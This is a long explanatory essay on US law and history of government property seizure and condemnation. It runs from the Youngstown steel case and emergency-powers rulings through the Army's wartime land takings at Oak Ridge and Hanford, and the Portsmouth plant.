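Later courts have relied most on Jackson's separate opinion, in which he argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject. He described three situations, which can be illustrated with an imaginary factory that makes guidance chips for missiles.

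**Congress has authorized the action.** Suppose Congress has approved the missile purchases, and the Pentagon orders chips under the Selective Service Act's seizure section, giving all the required notices. The company refuses the order, and the president takes over the plant. Jackson considered presidential power greatest here because it combines the president's own authority with everything Congress can delegate. The owner could still argue that officials had skipped a step the statute requires. Otherwise, the owner would have to show that the federal government as a whole lacked the power to seize the plant, which is close to hopeless for a weapons plant if the government compensates the owner.

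**Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on events than on legal theory and inaction by Congress can strengthen the president's position. Suppose a surprise attack destroys all but one of the factories that make the chips, and troops occupy the surviving one that night, before anyone can place an order or Congress can meet. The president would argue that Congress had never dealt with such a case. The owner would reply that Congress had already passed detailed laws on seizing plants. Jackson accepted that argument in the steel case, but it would be weaker on the night of an attack.

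**Congress has opposed the action.** Suppose carmakers run short of chips, and Congress votes down a bill that would let the government seize chip factories to supply them. The president seizes the missile chip factory anyway and switches it to car parts. The president could rely only on powers that Congress cannot limit, and the owner would very likely win in court. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had set out its own methods for obtaining military supplies and handling major strikes, and Truman's seizure was inconsistent with them.

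Jackson also answered the argument that Truman could seize the mills because he had already sent troops to Korea and they needed steel. Jackson found it alarming that a president could gain control of the country's industry by sending forces abroad on the president's own authority. He did not decide whether Korea was legally a war, so his answer does not settle how courts should read a statute that applies "in time of war".

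### The dissent's case

Vinson began with the Korean War, in which American forces had fought for almost two years and suffered more than 108,000 casualties. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid since the fighting started, and most of the increase in the Defense Department's budget went to equipment and supplies that required steel. Vinson argued that the president had a duty to carry out these programs and could not do so if the mills closed.

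The government supported this with sworn statements that the companies did not contradict. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett said military products used 84 percent of the national output of certain alloy steel. Ammunition took 35 percent of the output of another type of steel, and 80 percent of that ammunition was going to Korea. Vinson thought these facts set the case apart from the seizure of a shop or a single factory, because the country's entire basic steel production would have stopped.

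Vinson's second argument relied on earlier seizures. President Abraham Lincoln seized railroad and telegraph lines near Washington without a statute during the Civil War, and Congress confirmed the power months later. President Franklin Roosevelt took over an aircraft plant before the United States entered the Second World War, and Jackson, then attorney general, defended the seizure. After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt seized five more industrial companies and the nation's coal mines before Congress passed a seizure law for labor disputes in 1943. Vinson also stressed that Truman had reported to Congress at once and had invited it to overrule him.

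The record shows that presidents had often seized property first and found legal support later, but it is weaker evidence that they had the right to do so. Vinson acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never directly tested temporary seizures of industrial plants in an emergency. One of his main precedents, *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), concerned President William Howard Taft's decision to stop selling oil land that the government already owned, so it did not involve taking anyone's property. Jackson rejected the comparison with his own 1941 advice, saying the aircraft seizure differed too much to count even as a precedent.

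The evidence on steel was stronger, and the majority did not try to show that a shutdown would be harmless. But that evidence did not rebut Clark's and Burton's point that Congress had already set out procedures for such a crisis.

### Iranian claims and the border wall

The Supreme Court gave the executive more latitude in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). During the Iran hostage crisis, President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on foreign-owned property. To free the hostages in January 1981, the United States agreed to release Iranian assets and to move American companies' claims against Iran from American courts to international arbitration. Dames & Moore, an engineering company with a claim against Iran's atomic energy agency, challenged the arrangement. The Court upheld it on July 2, eight days after hearing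 arguments.

According to the Taiwanese Judicial Yuan's summary of *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1977 law authorized the president to cancel court holds on Iranian assets and order their transfer. The Court found that the terms of the law did not authorize the president to suspend the companies' claims, but it upheld the suspension based on related laws and Congress's long acceptance of presidents settling claims with foreign governments.

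The decision loosened the limit set in 1952, because the Court treated years of acceptance by Congress as a partial substitute for a statute. But it gives little support for seizing an American factory. Settling claims with foreign governments is diplomacy, and Congress had not rejected that practice as it had rejected plant seizures in 1947. The companies could also pursue their claims before an arbitration tribunal.

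The border wall litigation tested a statute that did grant an emergency power. In February 2019 Congress provided $1.375 billion for border barriers, far less than Trump had requested, and he declared a national emergency. Congress passed a resolution to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed it. In early September his administration used section 2808, the emergency military construction law, to redirect $3.6 billion to the barriers. Congress passed a second resolution later that month, and Trump vetoed it as well.

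The Ninth Circuit based its 2020 ruling on the conditions in the statute, not on whether there was a real emergency at the border. The judges found that the barriers mainly served the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian agency, and that the projects were not military construction. The government had argued that courts should defer to military officials about what the armed forces needed, but the court held that the officials still had to stay within the limits Congress had set.

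### Tariffs under emergency powers

The most recent major ruling is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the 1977 emergency powers law to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. The government argued that the president's power under the law to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property included taxing it.

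On February 20, 2026, the Court rejected that reading by six votes to three. The majority noted that the law never mentions tariffs or duties, and that Congress uses those words, usually with limits on the rate or duration, when it delegates the power to impose them. No president had used the law for tariffs in its nearly 50 years. The government had conceded that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so its case depended on the statute. The majority also described *Dames & Moore* as "exceedingly narrow", which makes it harder to cite that case as general support for emergency action.

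The six justices disagreed about method. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to use a power of great economic and political importance. They said the doctrine applies to emergency laws too. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that tariffs are a way of regulating imports and that courts should read the president's powers more generously in foreign affairs.

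The ruling matters for property because the 1977 law also lets a president "direct and compel" the "use" of foreign-owned property. A government might claim that those words allow it to run a foreign-owned chip plant. After *Learning Resources*, the owner could reply that Congress writes plant-seizure powers explicitly, with conditions and payment rules, and did not do so in this law. The government would answer that the tariff case concerned the power to tax, which belongs especially to Congress. Douglas's 1952 argument would help the owner, since a seizure also commits public money.

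Within hours of the ruling, the Trump administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law, Section 122, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law limits tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days. A president who loses under one statute can often turn to another, but has to accept its limits.

Trump has since raised the same problem with data centers. On November 20, 2026, he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American technology companies that build AI data centers abroad and said the United States would not allow them to do so. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) reported that he named no law that would permit either step. The threat has no legal effect on the companies unless the government finds a statute that supports it.

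### What judges will and will not review

Courts defer heavily to a president's finding that an emergency exists. In 1952 the dissenters assumed, without deciding, that judges could examine such a finding, and the majority ruled against Truman without disputing that the strike was dangerous. In 2020 Trevor McFadden, a federal judge in Washington, held that courts could not decide whether conditions at the Mexican border were a national emergency. The government took the same position in the tariff case, which the Supreme Court decided without ruling on whether Trump's emergencies were genuine.

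Deferring to the president on whether an emergency exists can lead judges to read the statute more narrowly. Roberts, writing for three justices, wrote that under the government's reading, a president could impose unlimited tariffs after declaring an emergency that no court could review and that Congress could end only with a veto-proof majority. He thought it unlikely that Congress would grant so much power in vague language. He also noted that dozens of emergencies declared under the 1977 law remain in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis.

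Judges defer much less on what a statute permits. They interpret its words themselves, and courts have ruled that Truman lacked authority for the steel seizure and that Trump lacked it for his border wall and tariffs. *Dames & Moore* is the main exception, and it involved a settlement with a foreign government.

The owner of a seized factory therefore has the best arguments on whether the seizure met the conditions in the law. A judge is unlikely to overrule a president's statement that national security requires prompt delivery of missile chips, but could decide whether Congress had authorized the purchase, whether the company had received a valid order and whether it had refused or failed to fill it.

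Even an owner with a good argument may not get the property back quickly. The steel companies waited 55 days, although the Supreme Court moved unusually fast. Importers waited about a year for the tariff ruling, by which time the government had collected more than $130 billion.

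## Taking land within weeks, as at Oak Ridge in 1942

When the Army wanted farmland in eastern Tennessee for its uranium plants, it had the kind of statutory authority that Truman lacked ten years later. The Second War Powers Act let the Army enter land as soon as it filed suit, and the Declaration of Taking Act of 1931 let it take ownership before anyone had settled the price. The Army called the site the Clinton Engineer Works, and the town it built there became Oak Ridge.

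### The steps and their dates

The Manhattan District recorded the procedure in its volume on the land purchases. Several steps overlapped.

1. The Army estimated the cost of the whole site. Such an estimate, called a gross appraisal, gives a rough total before anyone values individual farms. The first one, on August 3, 1942, put about 80,000 acres at roughly $4.5 million. A second, on September 26, cut the site to 56,200 acres and the estimate to $3.5 million. (The figure is $3.6 million in the volume's summary, but $3.5 million in its main text and in the directive that followed.)
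2. The Under Secretary of War issued a directive on September 29 to acquire the 56,200 acres in fee title. A field office had opened in Harriman, Tennessee, the day before, with a staff of 54 that included 17 appraisers and five lawyers.
3. Government lawyers filed a petition in condemnation on October 6, and the judge's order of possession took effect the next day. Owners could keep using their land as long as they did not interfere with the project. If an owner and the government disagreed about whether the government needed a tract to itself at once, the judge would decide.
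4. The staff worked through the site in segments. Lawyers traced the owners, engineers drew maps from deeds and aerial photographs, and appraisers valued each tract, using 40 recent local sales as a guide.
5. The project office told owners when to leave. Those on land the builders needed first had until November 15, a second group had until December 1, and the rest had until various dates in January and February 1943.
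6. The government filed declarations of taking in batches, each with a deposit equal to the appraised value. The first batches reached the court around November 18. By the end of November they covered 123 tracts, and by mid-May 1943 they covered 743.
7. Owners asked the court for part of the deposit. The War Department's usual practice was to let them draw 85 to 90 percent at once, but at Clinton the customary share was 75 percent, and an owner with a doubtful title could get less.
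8. Negotiators tried to agree on a final price with each owner. If they failed, a jury set it. Drawing on the deposit did not cost an owner the right to contest the price.

Army real estate staff began working on the estimate in late July, about two months before Groves approved the site. Without this work, the lawyers would have had no defined boundary to put in the petition.

The first owners had to leave by November 15, about three days before the government filed its first declarations, so they had no deposit to draw on yet. The Army let some people stay longer if they could not afford to move, and arranged part payment before they left. It reported that it never had to ask the court to evict anyone.

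Owners received more forceful messages than that suggests. Tennessee Magazine's *The story behind historic War Department letter* describes a form letter that gave Paralee Raby, who owned about 15 acres, roughly three weeks to leave by December 1. Some residents learned the news from notices nailed to their fence posts, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Civilian Displacement* (2017) reproduces a court clerk's notice ordering the occupants of James Jett's 106 acres to leave "immediately". The notice cited a judgment of February 15, 1943, and still gave the purpose of the taking as the "Kingston Demolition Range", the cover name from the previous summer.

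### Why the Army did not simply buy the farms

In a typical direct purchase by the War Department, a negotiator got the owner to sign an option, lawyers cleared up the title, officials in Washington approved the file, and the owner exchanged a deed for a check. An owner who could not prove good title could not complete the sale. The Army's preliminary checks found so many defective titles in the Clinton area that it judged direct purchase unworkable.

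Condemnation avoided this problem because the suit was against the land itself. The government could take title without knowing who all the owners were, and the court held the money while claimants proved their shares. The Army also expected condemnation to get owners their first payments sooner.

The later record only partly supports this reasoning. Project lawyers had cured about 90 percent of the defective titles by May 1, 1943, at no cost to the owners. In January 1943 the War and Justice departments agreed on a faster form of direct purchase that did not need a preliminary opinion from the Attorney General. By then the government had taken title to 184 Clinton tracts and prepared the remaining declarations, so it continued with condemnation.

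When the Army enlarged the site, it did buy directly from owners, acquiring 15 of 18 tracts for one access road and 32 of 38 easements for another. These were mostly narrow strips, and no family had to give up a whole farm, so these purchases do not prove that direct purchase would have worked for the main site in the fall of 1942.

Condemnation also caused a problem the Army had not expected. Deposits are public court records, and three local newspapers printed the amounts as soon as the government filed them. Owners could compare their figures with their neighbors', and many had already hired lawyers for the condemnation case. The Manhattan District concluded that publication had seriously slowed its negotiations, and that buying land directly would have kept prices private until the deals closed.

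### How the Declaration of Taking Act works

Congress passed the Declaration of Taking Act on February 26, 1931, to let the government start building before a condemnation case ended. The Act remains in force in Title 40 of the U.S. Code. An official with the power to acquire the land signs a declaration, which the government can file with its petition or at any time before judgment. The declaration must state the legal authority for the taking and the public use, describe the land and the interest taken, include a plan, and estimate just compensation.

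When title passes to the government, the owners get a right to just compensation in place of the land. An appeal does not delay the transfer. In *United States v. Certain Lands* (1941), a federal court in New York held that title passed immediately even though state law provided no way to transfer it before a case ended.

The court sets the date and terms on which the occupants must leave, so the government cannot automatically move in once it has title. The court can also make orders about mortgages, rents, taxes and insurance. At Clinton, the wartime statute and the October order had already given the government possession, so the declarations mainly transferred ownership and released money.

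The estimate does not limit the owner's final compensation. Suppose the government deposits $100,000 for a farm, and eighteen months later a jury values it at $140,000. The court enters a judgment against the government for the remaining $40,000. Under the current rules, the government owes interest only on that $40,000, compounded annually at the yield on one-year Treasury securities. If the yield stays at 4 percent, the owner earns $1,600 in the first year and $832 in the next six months.

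An owner can also lose money at trial. In *United States v. Miller*, a 1943 Supreme Court case summarized by the legal reference site law.co, the government took California land to move railroad tracks. The jury awarded the owners less than the deposit they had withdrawn, and the Court upheld an order that they repay the difference. Owners who have already spent the deposit on another farm therefore take a risk by going to trial.

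Under the Act, filing the declaration also commits the government to pay whatever the court finally awards, so the head of the agency must first believe that the award will probably fall within any price limit Congress has set. The government cannot drop the case afterward if a jury sets a high price. On October 21, 1942, two weeks after the Clinton petition, Congress added a limited exception that lets the Attorney General agree to exclude part of the property from a taking.

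### Scarce farms and higher verdicts

The Clinton project displaced about 3,000 people, according to the museum. Replacement farms were already scarce. The Tennessee Valley Authority had recently acquired much of the best bottomland in the area, and asking prices rose for many miles around once so many families began looking at once. Some families had already moved once or twice, for Norris Dam or the Great Smoky Mountains National Park.

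Few farmers had cash for a move they had not planned. Trucks were hard to find, the government was rationing tires and gasoline, and construction workers had begun to occupy houses the families might have used. The War Department had no money for moving costs. It turned for help to a farm loan agency, the agricultural extension service and the local war board, but they had neither the funds nor the facilities. Jett's granddaughter, Reba Holmberg, recalled that the authorities would not let her family remove crops from the fields because they feared someone might hide in the hay or corn stacks.

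Federal condemnation cases followed state procedure at the time, so the government first tried to settle disputed prices through a jury of view, as Tennessee law provided. The jury, usually five people, inspected the land, heard testimony and assessed the owner's loss. Either side could reject the result and ask for an ordinary trial. For one 145-acre farm, the government had deposited $8,572, the jury of view set the loss at $12,250, and a trial jury later awarded $16,000. After five cases, the two sides still disagreed so widely that the project sent no more cases to juries of view, because it expected appeals in all of them.

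The first full trial, on May 18, 1943, was over a tract owned by C. W. Peak. The War Department had appraised it at $15,000, and the jury awarded $22,000. Early verdicts like this one encouraged other owners to refuse settlements.

The Justice Department needed appraisals it could defend in court, so three to six local men reviewed disputed appraisals alongside the regular appraisers. They raised those appraisals by about 15 percent, and juries still awarded more. The government eventually took 806 tracts in fee title, including a few later additions to the site.

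| How the owner and the government settled the price | Tracts | Original appraisals | Appraisals after review | Amount paid | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner accepted the appraised value or less | 506 | $938,000 | $938,000 | $934,000 | −0.4% |
| Owner negotiated a higher price | 151 | $481,000 | $578,000 | $641,000 | +33% |
| Jury set the price | 149 | $717,000 | $802,000 | $1,011,000 | +41% |
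| All tracts | 806 | $2,136,000 | $2,317,000 | $2,585,000 | +21% |

The Army paid about $2.59 million in total, well below its advance estimate of $3.5 million, partly because the estimate also covered relocating roads and utilities. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Site Selection* puts the cost at about $3.5 million, which matches that estimate rather than the amount paid.

Many owners said that the appraisals were only half the true value of their land. The Army answered that this would imply an average of $77.40 an acre, when the final average was $46.86. That reply is partly circular, since almost two-thirds of the tracts had sold at or below the Army's own figure. The Army had better evidence from eighteen 1942 sales in and around the site, which averaged $22.46 an acre, against an average original appraisal of $38.70. George Farrell, an Agriculture Department economist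 who reviewed the work that spring, found no recent sale at the prices owners were asking. He also doubted their claims of 100 bushels of corn an acre, because most of the fields he saw might produce 40 in a good year.

The jury verdicts suggest that the original appraisals were too low for many tracts. Owners with the strongest cases had the most reason to go to trial, so the 41 percent increase cannot be taken as typical of the whole site. But owners who signed early got none of the later increases, even if appraisers had undervalued their land too. Local knowledge may also have mattered, since owners accepted the original figure for about 70 percent of the tracts valued by Tennessee appraisers and about 59 percent of those valued by appraisers from other states. The Army called the difference immaterial.

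### The 1943 House inquiry

Representative John Jennings Jr. of Tennessee asked for an investigation in July 1943, and three members of the House Military Affairs Committee held hearings at Clinton on August 11 and at Kingston on August 12. Owners said that they had sold belongings at a loss on short notice, that some appraisers had never met them or walked the property, and that negotiators had misled them about when they would be paid.

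The subcommittee's chairman, Clifford Davis, released ten recommendations, which the *Knoxville Journal* printed on December 6. They included reviewing the payments to owners whom negotiators had persuaded to accept too little, using appraisers who knew the area, and putting every promise in writing. The Army rejected this review as impracticable because owners might falsely claim coercion. It said it could not have found enough qualified local appraisers and that it already told its staff not to make oral promises.

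The Army acknowledged one proven case of misconduct. A negotiator misled landowner Harvey Gray about how much he would receive after paying off a federal farm loan, and gave him too little time to think. The project returned Gray's signed agreement and dismissed the negotiator. A jury then awarded Gray about $2,000 more than the deposit.

Davis's subcommittee also wanted the War Department to consider what it cost owners to start again on a comparable farm. The Army replied that under Supreme Court decisions it could not pay relocation costs when it took fee title, and that Congress would have to change the law. The hearings came too late to affect the taking itself, because by mid-May the government held title to more than 90 percent of the tracts it would take in full.

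### Portsmouth, Ohio, in 1952

The Atomic Energy Commission used condemnation again for a uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, but the site was public knowledge from the start. The commission weighed power, water, labor, transport and climate in choosing it, according to PORTS Virtual Museum's *Site Selection*. It had dropped Louisville, Kentucky, by March 1952 after business and civic groups there protested, according to the museum's *The Cold War and Portsmouth's Role*. The residents around Clinton had no chance to object to the choice of site.

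An open search also gives landowners and speculators time to raise prices. The Cincinnati Enquirer's *Values Soaring In Rural Area* (July 1952) reported a land boom in Lawrence County, another rural part of southern Ohio, where people had heard rumors of an atomic plant, oil, uranium and a large coal mine. The newspaper considered coal the most likely explanation, so the boom is only weak evidence of the atomic plant's effect on prices, though it does show how quickly a rumor could affect them.

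On August 11 the commission's general manager, M. W. Boyer, asked the Army Corps of Engineers to start acquiring the land. When the commission announced the site the next day, the Justice Department started condemnation proceedings on every affected tract at the same time "to prohibit speculation and soaring prices", according to PORTS Virtual Museum's *Land Acquisition Procedure*. The Corps ran the work from an office in nearby Waverly.

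Suing for every tract at once stops a speculator from buying a key parcel after the announcement and holding out for more. It does not lock in the price by itself, because compensation is based on the land's value on the date of the taking. At Clinton, the government sued for the whole area on the first day but spread its declarations of taking over more than a year. Land values rose in the meantime, so reviewers had to raise some appraisals. To lock in prices as well, the government has to file its declarations early, which means having maps and appraisals ready before the announcement.

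The Portsmouth site was also about one-fifteenth the size of Clinton. The U.S. Department of Energy lists it at 3,777 acres and says the plant began enriching uranium in 1956.

### What a project today would have to add

The U.S. Code requires the Justice Department to begin a condemnation case within 30 days of an agency's request. But a military department could not lawfully repeat the Clinton schedule without meeting several newer requirements. In 2006 Congress stated in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code that the Defense Department should buy from willing sellers and use condemnation only as a last resort, for compelling national security needs or at the seller's request. That statement does not bind the department.

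#### Relocation payments

The Uniform Relocation Assistance and Real Property Acquisition Policies Act of 1970 provided for the payments that the Army said it could not make in 1943. It covers moving costs for households, farms and businesses that a federal project displaces. Homeowners can receive an extra payment if a comparable house costs more than the government paid for theirs, and tenants can get help with rent. An agency can exceed the payment ceilings when people could not otherwise find suitable housing.

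The 1970 law also directs agencies to let owners accompany the appraiser, to give occupants at least 90 days' written notice, and not to make owners leave before the agency has paid them or deposited its appraised value in court. The first Clinton evacuations would have broken the last two rules. However, owners cannot use these rules to stop a taking, because agencies need to follow them only as far as practicable, and under the law they create no rights and do not affect the validity of an acquisition.

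A separate rule gives displaced people firmer protection. They cannot be made to leave a home before they have had a reasonable opportunity to move to a comparable one. The rule has an exception for a national emergency declared by the president, so a president who declared one for a strategic project could remove the delay. The government would still owe the relocation payments.

#### Environmental review

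The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before committing to them. Amendments in 2023 set a limit of two years for a full impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, although agencies can extend both. The one-year limit is about twenty times the 18 days between Groves's approval and possession.

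There are several ways to shorten or avoid this review:

- An agency can use a categorical exclusion, a standing exemption for types of action that normally have little effect. A large new plant would rarely qualify.
- White House rules long allowed "alternative arrangements" in an emergency. The White House withdrew those rules in 2025, so the answer now depends mainly on each agency's own procedures.
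- An agency can keep classified parts of a review secret. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish a study that would reveal whether it planned to store nuclear weapons at a particular site.
- Congress can waive the law for a class of projects, as it did by letting the homeland security secretary set aside environmental laws to build border barriers.
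- Section 2808, the emergency military construction power, applies "without regard to any other provision of law". The government can argue that this covers environmental review, but only for projects that meet the section's own conditions.

#### Cost limits

10 U.S.C. 2664 requires express authority from Congress for a land purchase and also limits cost overruns. A project's cost may exceed its appropriation by up to 25 percent or by up to twice the legal maximum for a minor military construction project, whichever is less. The second limit is lower when the appropriation is more than eight times that maximum. In a condemnation, the department compares the limit with the amount it plans to deposit in court.

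A department can go higher if its secretary approves and notifies the congressional defense committees, and the department then waits 14 days before awarding a contract. The same procedure applies to cutting the size of the acquisition by more than 25 percent.

These limits do not apply to a jury's award. The U.S. Code requires the department to pay any deficiency judgment promptly from military construction funds, regardless of the original budget. An agency can stay within the limit by making a low deposit, then pay much more after trial. At Clinton, tracts that went to a jury cost 41 percent more than the original appraisals. Under today's rules, none of that increase would have required advance notice to Congress.

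## Choosing how much control to take, as at Hanford and Los Alamos

At Oak Ridge the Army took full title to nearly all the land inside the site boundary. Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, was more than seven times as large, and the Army took full title to about 127,000 acres there, less than a third of the site. It leased another 189,000 acres. Private owners kept 41,000 acres but agreed to limits on how they could use them, and the federal government already owned the remaining 71,000.

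An agency can control land without owning it. Under a lease, the owner keeps title and collects rent but usually has to stay off the land. An easement gives the government the right to use land for one purpose, such as a road or a power line. A restriction on use leaves the owner in place but forbids certain activities. The Army used all three at Hanford, and the Manhattan District recorded the acreage and most of the prices.

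| Interest | Amount at Hanford | Price there | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full title | 127,397 acres in 2,008 tracts | About $40 an acre on average, buildings included | The government can demolish, build and stay for good | Highest price and most lawsuits; nothing in the taking itself obliges the government to give the land back |
| Lease | 188,878 acres in 866 tracts | About 10.6 cents an acre a year | Keeps people out at little initial cost; the owner gets the land back when the lease ends | Rent adds up over a long stay; a poor fit for permanent buildings or contaminated ground |
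| Easement | 651 acres in 85 tracts | No separate figure | Covers only the strip the government needs | Gives no control over the land on either side |
| Restriction on use | 40,660 acres in 258 tracts | Usually $1 a tract, paid once | Almost free; owners keep their homes and farms | People remain nearby, so it does less for secrecy and safety |

Leasing saved less than the table suggests. The land the Army bought included orchards, houses and whole villages, while the leases covered mostly unimproved grazing land. In April 1944 the government agreed to pay up to $1.50 an acre for the grazing land it still had to buy. At about ten cents an acre a year, rent would reach that price in about 14 years, and the government could renew most of the leases for up to 25. Leasing therefore saved money only if the government left early. It also gave owners less to fight about.

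The choice of property interest made little difference to how soon the government could enter. On April 23, 1943, before the Army had negotiated any leases, a federal judge granted it possession of the lease area, effective November 15. Owners who did not reach an agreement could lose more rights to their land. If lease talks failed, the Army usually had to condemn full title. It also moved some tracts from the restriction group to the lease group because their owners refused to sign or could not be found.

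### How the Army drew the zones

The Army's first appraisal of the Hanford site, on January 21, 1943, covered about 1,290 square miles. A second appraisal two days later cut the site to about 670. In the final layout, the Army wanted full title to a central core about 14 miles across, and it leased a surrounding ring about 4 miles wide. Restriction agreements covered certain approaches to the site.

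The core contained the villages of Hanford and White Bluffs. The Army also took full title to Richland, a village outside the core that housed workers for DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the plant. Richland and its irrigated farms were expensive. The Office of the Chief of Engineers' *Basic Data on Hanford Engineer Works* (1943) put the core at about 176,000 acres and $3.3 million, and a second purchase area, apparently Richland, at 17,500 acres and $1.5 million. The second area made up 9 percent of the combined acreage and almost a third of the combined estimated price.

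Safety was one reason for controlling so much land. According to the Department of Energy, scientists in Chicago thought that a sudden release of radioactivity could, in some weather, create a hazard as far as 40 miles away. Groves wanted DuPont to consider this when it recommended how much land to acquire. The site was only about 29 miles across, so the land purchases kept people away from the places where an accident would be worst but could not have protected everyone within 40 miles.

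The Army also considered secrecy and security when setting the terms. It closed the roads in the areas it bought or leased, but left them open where it had only restriction agreements. Owners who signed those agreements promised that, until six months after the war, they would allow no use of their land "that may result in any increase in population of the area".

### Possession without removal

Neither the Army nor DuPont expected large-scale construction before the summer of 1943, so Groves could try a gentler procedure at Hanford than at Oak Ridge. On February 23, Judge Lewis Schwellenbach gave the government possession of 193,833 acres. According to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Site Acquisition*, government lawyers then delayed the declarations of taking while negotiators tried to buy as many tracts as possible. Officials hoped to settle more cases out of court and let farmers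 bring in a wartime harvest.

Residents received confusing instructions. Letters dated March 6 told most of them to leave within 30 days, but the Army let people with farms near the edge of the site stay until after the fall harvest (Schroeder, *Displacement at Hanford*). The Army cleared the first construction areas by April 28.

The first owner signed an option to sell on March 10. The next day Mark Moulton, a lawyer for the two irrigation districts inside the site, came to the project office to discuss compensation. Irrigation districts are local bodies that supply farmers with water, so the landowners already had boards and lawyers who could organize them.

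The districts also had bonds to repay, and the Army was slow to decide who would repay them. It first thought that landowners might have to do so from the sale of their farms. It did not decide until June 26 to take over the districts' assets and pay the bonds itself. Meanwhile, the Richland district warned its members that signing an option meant giving up their share of those assets. Appraisers working for the state and the district also valued the land far above the Army's figures, which gave owners a good reason to wait.

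The dispute reached the White House because officials feared food shortages. At a Cabinet meeting on June 17, President Roosevelt asked whether the plant could go somewhere else. Groves told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that no other place in the country would do as well, and Stimson reassured the president.

By then the government owned some farms while the original owners still worked others, sometimes next door. People were stealing fruit, and the Army found it hard to control who was on the site. On July 5 it gave all remaining owners and residents two days' notice to leave the purchase area. It then brought in federal prisoners to pick the crops, which angered the former owners further.

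At least one farmer received a different kind of order. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces a notice requiring Paul Bruggemann, a White Bluffs fruit grower, to leave a "Total Exclusion Area" by September 30. The notice relied on a proclamation by the Army's Western Defense Command, so its authority came from control over where people could be, regardless of who owned the farm.

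### Why prices rose

Because of the delay, appraisers had to value the land as of a later date. They had first valued every tract as of February 23, when the crops were dormant and added nothing to the price. The Justice Department then decided that the valuation date should be the day the government filed a declaration of taking for a tract or physically took it over, whichever came first. By then the asparagus, cherries or apricots had grown, in an unusually good season with rising prices. The Office of the Chief of Engineers estimated that the year's crop was worth up to $1.5 million, compared with about $5.2 million for the whole acquisition, so including it could raise a farm's value considerably.

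The Army had to revise its appraisals for every tract it had not yet bought, and nearly all the values went up. Filing declarations in February would have prevented this, but the Army would have had to give up its plan to buy first and sue later.

Secrecy raised the price of land by turning people against the government. As in Tennessee, the Army explained nothing, and residents came to believe that it was taking their farms for a private company. At Hanford they thought the company was DuPont, whose name appeared on workers' identification badges. Some potential jurors believed this too.

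Secrecy also made trials riskier for the government than for the owners, who had no secret to protect and so no such reason to hurry. Groves (1944) reported in a March memorandum, *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington*, that only 110 of the 1,203 condemned tracts had reached final payment. He wanted the cases closed quickly to protect the secret, and he asked for more lawyers and judges. He also wanted to stop juries from visiting the land they were valuing, because a visit would take them inside the site.

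Slow payment made things worse. The owner of the first tract under option had a check within two months. Owners facing condemnation waited longer, because the judge would not release any of the deposit until their titles were completely clear. The government first asked the court to release money on May 29, but none reached the owners until July.

The first jury trials began on October 7, 1943, and the awards were far above the government's appraisals. Some juries later awarded more than the owners' witnesses had asked for. After the first awards, few owners had reason to settle. The Army had been closing about 108 tracts a month since March, but over the next six months it closed fewer than seven a month. It had 678 signed options the day after the trials began, and by the end of 1946 it had added only 23.

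### The quarrel with Littell

In April 1944 the War Department and Norman Littell, the assistant attorney general in charge of the Justice Department's land cases, agreed to relax the limits on settlements, reasoning that higher offers would cost less than going to trial. Negotiators could now offer up to 20 percent more than the highest appraisal of farmland. Settlements recovered to about 75 a month.

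On October 13, 1944, Littell turned against the War Department's appraisals, telling Schwellenbach in open court that they contained basic errors and asking him to schedule no more trials for the time being. Littell's staff had reappraised 80 of the 771 remaining tracts as a sample, and he promised to review the rest. The speech surprised the War Department, which the Justice Department was representing in these cases, and came at an awkward time for the government.

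The War Department objected that Littell's chief appraiser had held a pass to the site for only eight days in August and inspected it in a general way. Littell lost his post on November 30, and the Army reported better cooperation afterward. There were still 237 open condemnation cases when the Atomic Energy Commission took over the site at the end of 1946.

The land bought in full title had cost about $5.1 million by then, close to the original estimate. But that estimate assumed full title to about 194,000 acres, including federal land. The final purchase area, counted the same way, was roughly 154,000 acres, so the average price per acre had risen.

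### Whose appraisals were right

Landowners said the appraisers had ignored much of what made a farm valuable. Walt Grisham, whose family had 28 days to leave, said the family's appraisal listed no buildings, fences or irrigation system. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Evicted from the Land*, Annette Heriford recalls an offer of $1,700 for her family's 30 acres, when the pump alone had cost $895. The narrator says the government offered 25 cents an acre, but Heriford's figures come to about $57 an acre.

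Lloyd Wiehl, a local lawyer, complained that the appraisers came from places like Montana and did not understand fruit farming. The Army replied that most of them lived or had lived in Washington State. The Army's list of 22 appraisers partly supports both points. Many came from Spokane, in the dry east of the state, but only three then lived in the Yakima Valley, the fruit-growing area next to the site.

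The Army's best evidence was a check in August 1943, when two local real estate men valued 140 tracts at 2.8 percent less in total than the original appraisers had. This makes a general bias against owners less likely, although the Army was paying the two men, and their figures for particular items often differed from the original ones. The check is also little help in judging whether the Army treated individual owners fairly. Landowners accused negotiators of high-pressure tactics. The project manager responded in May with a form letter that gave owners seven days to accept or have their case sent to court, and about 100 signed.

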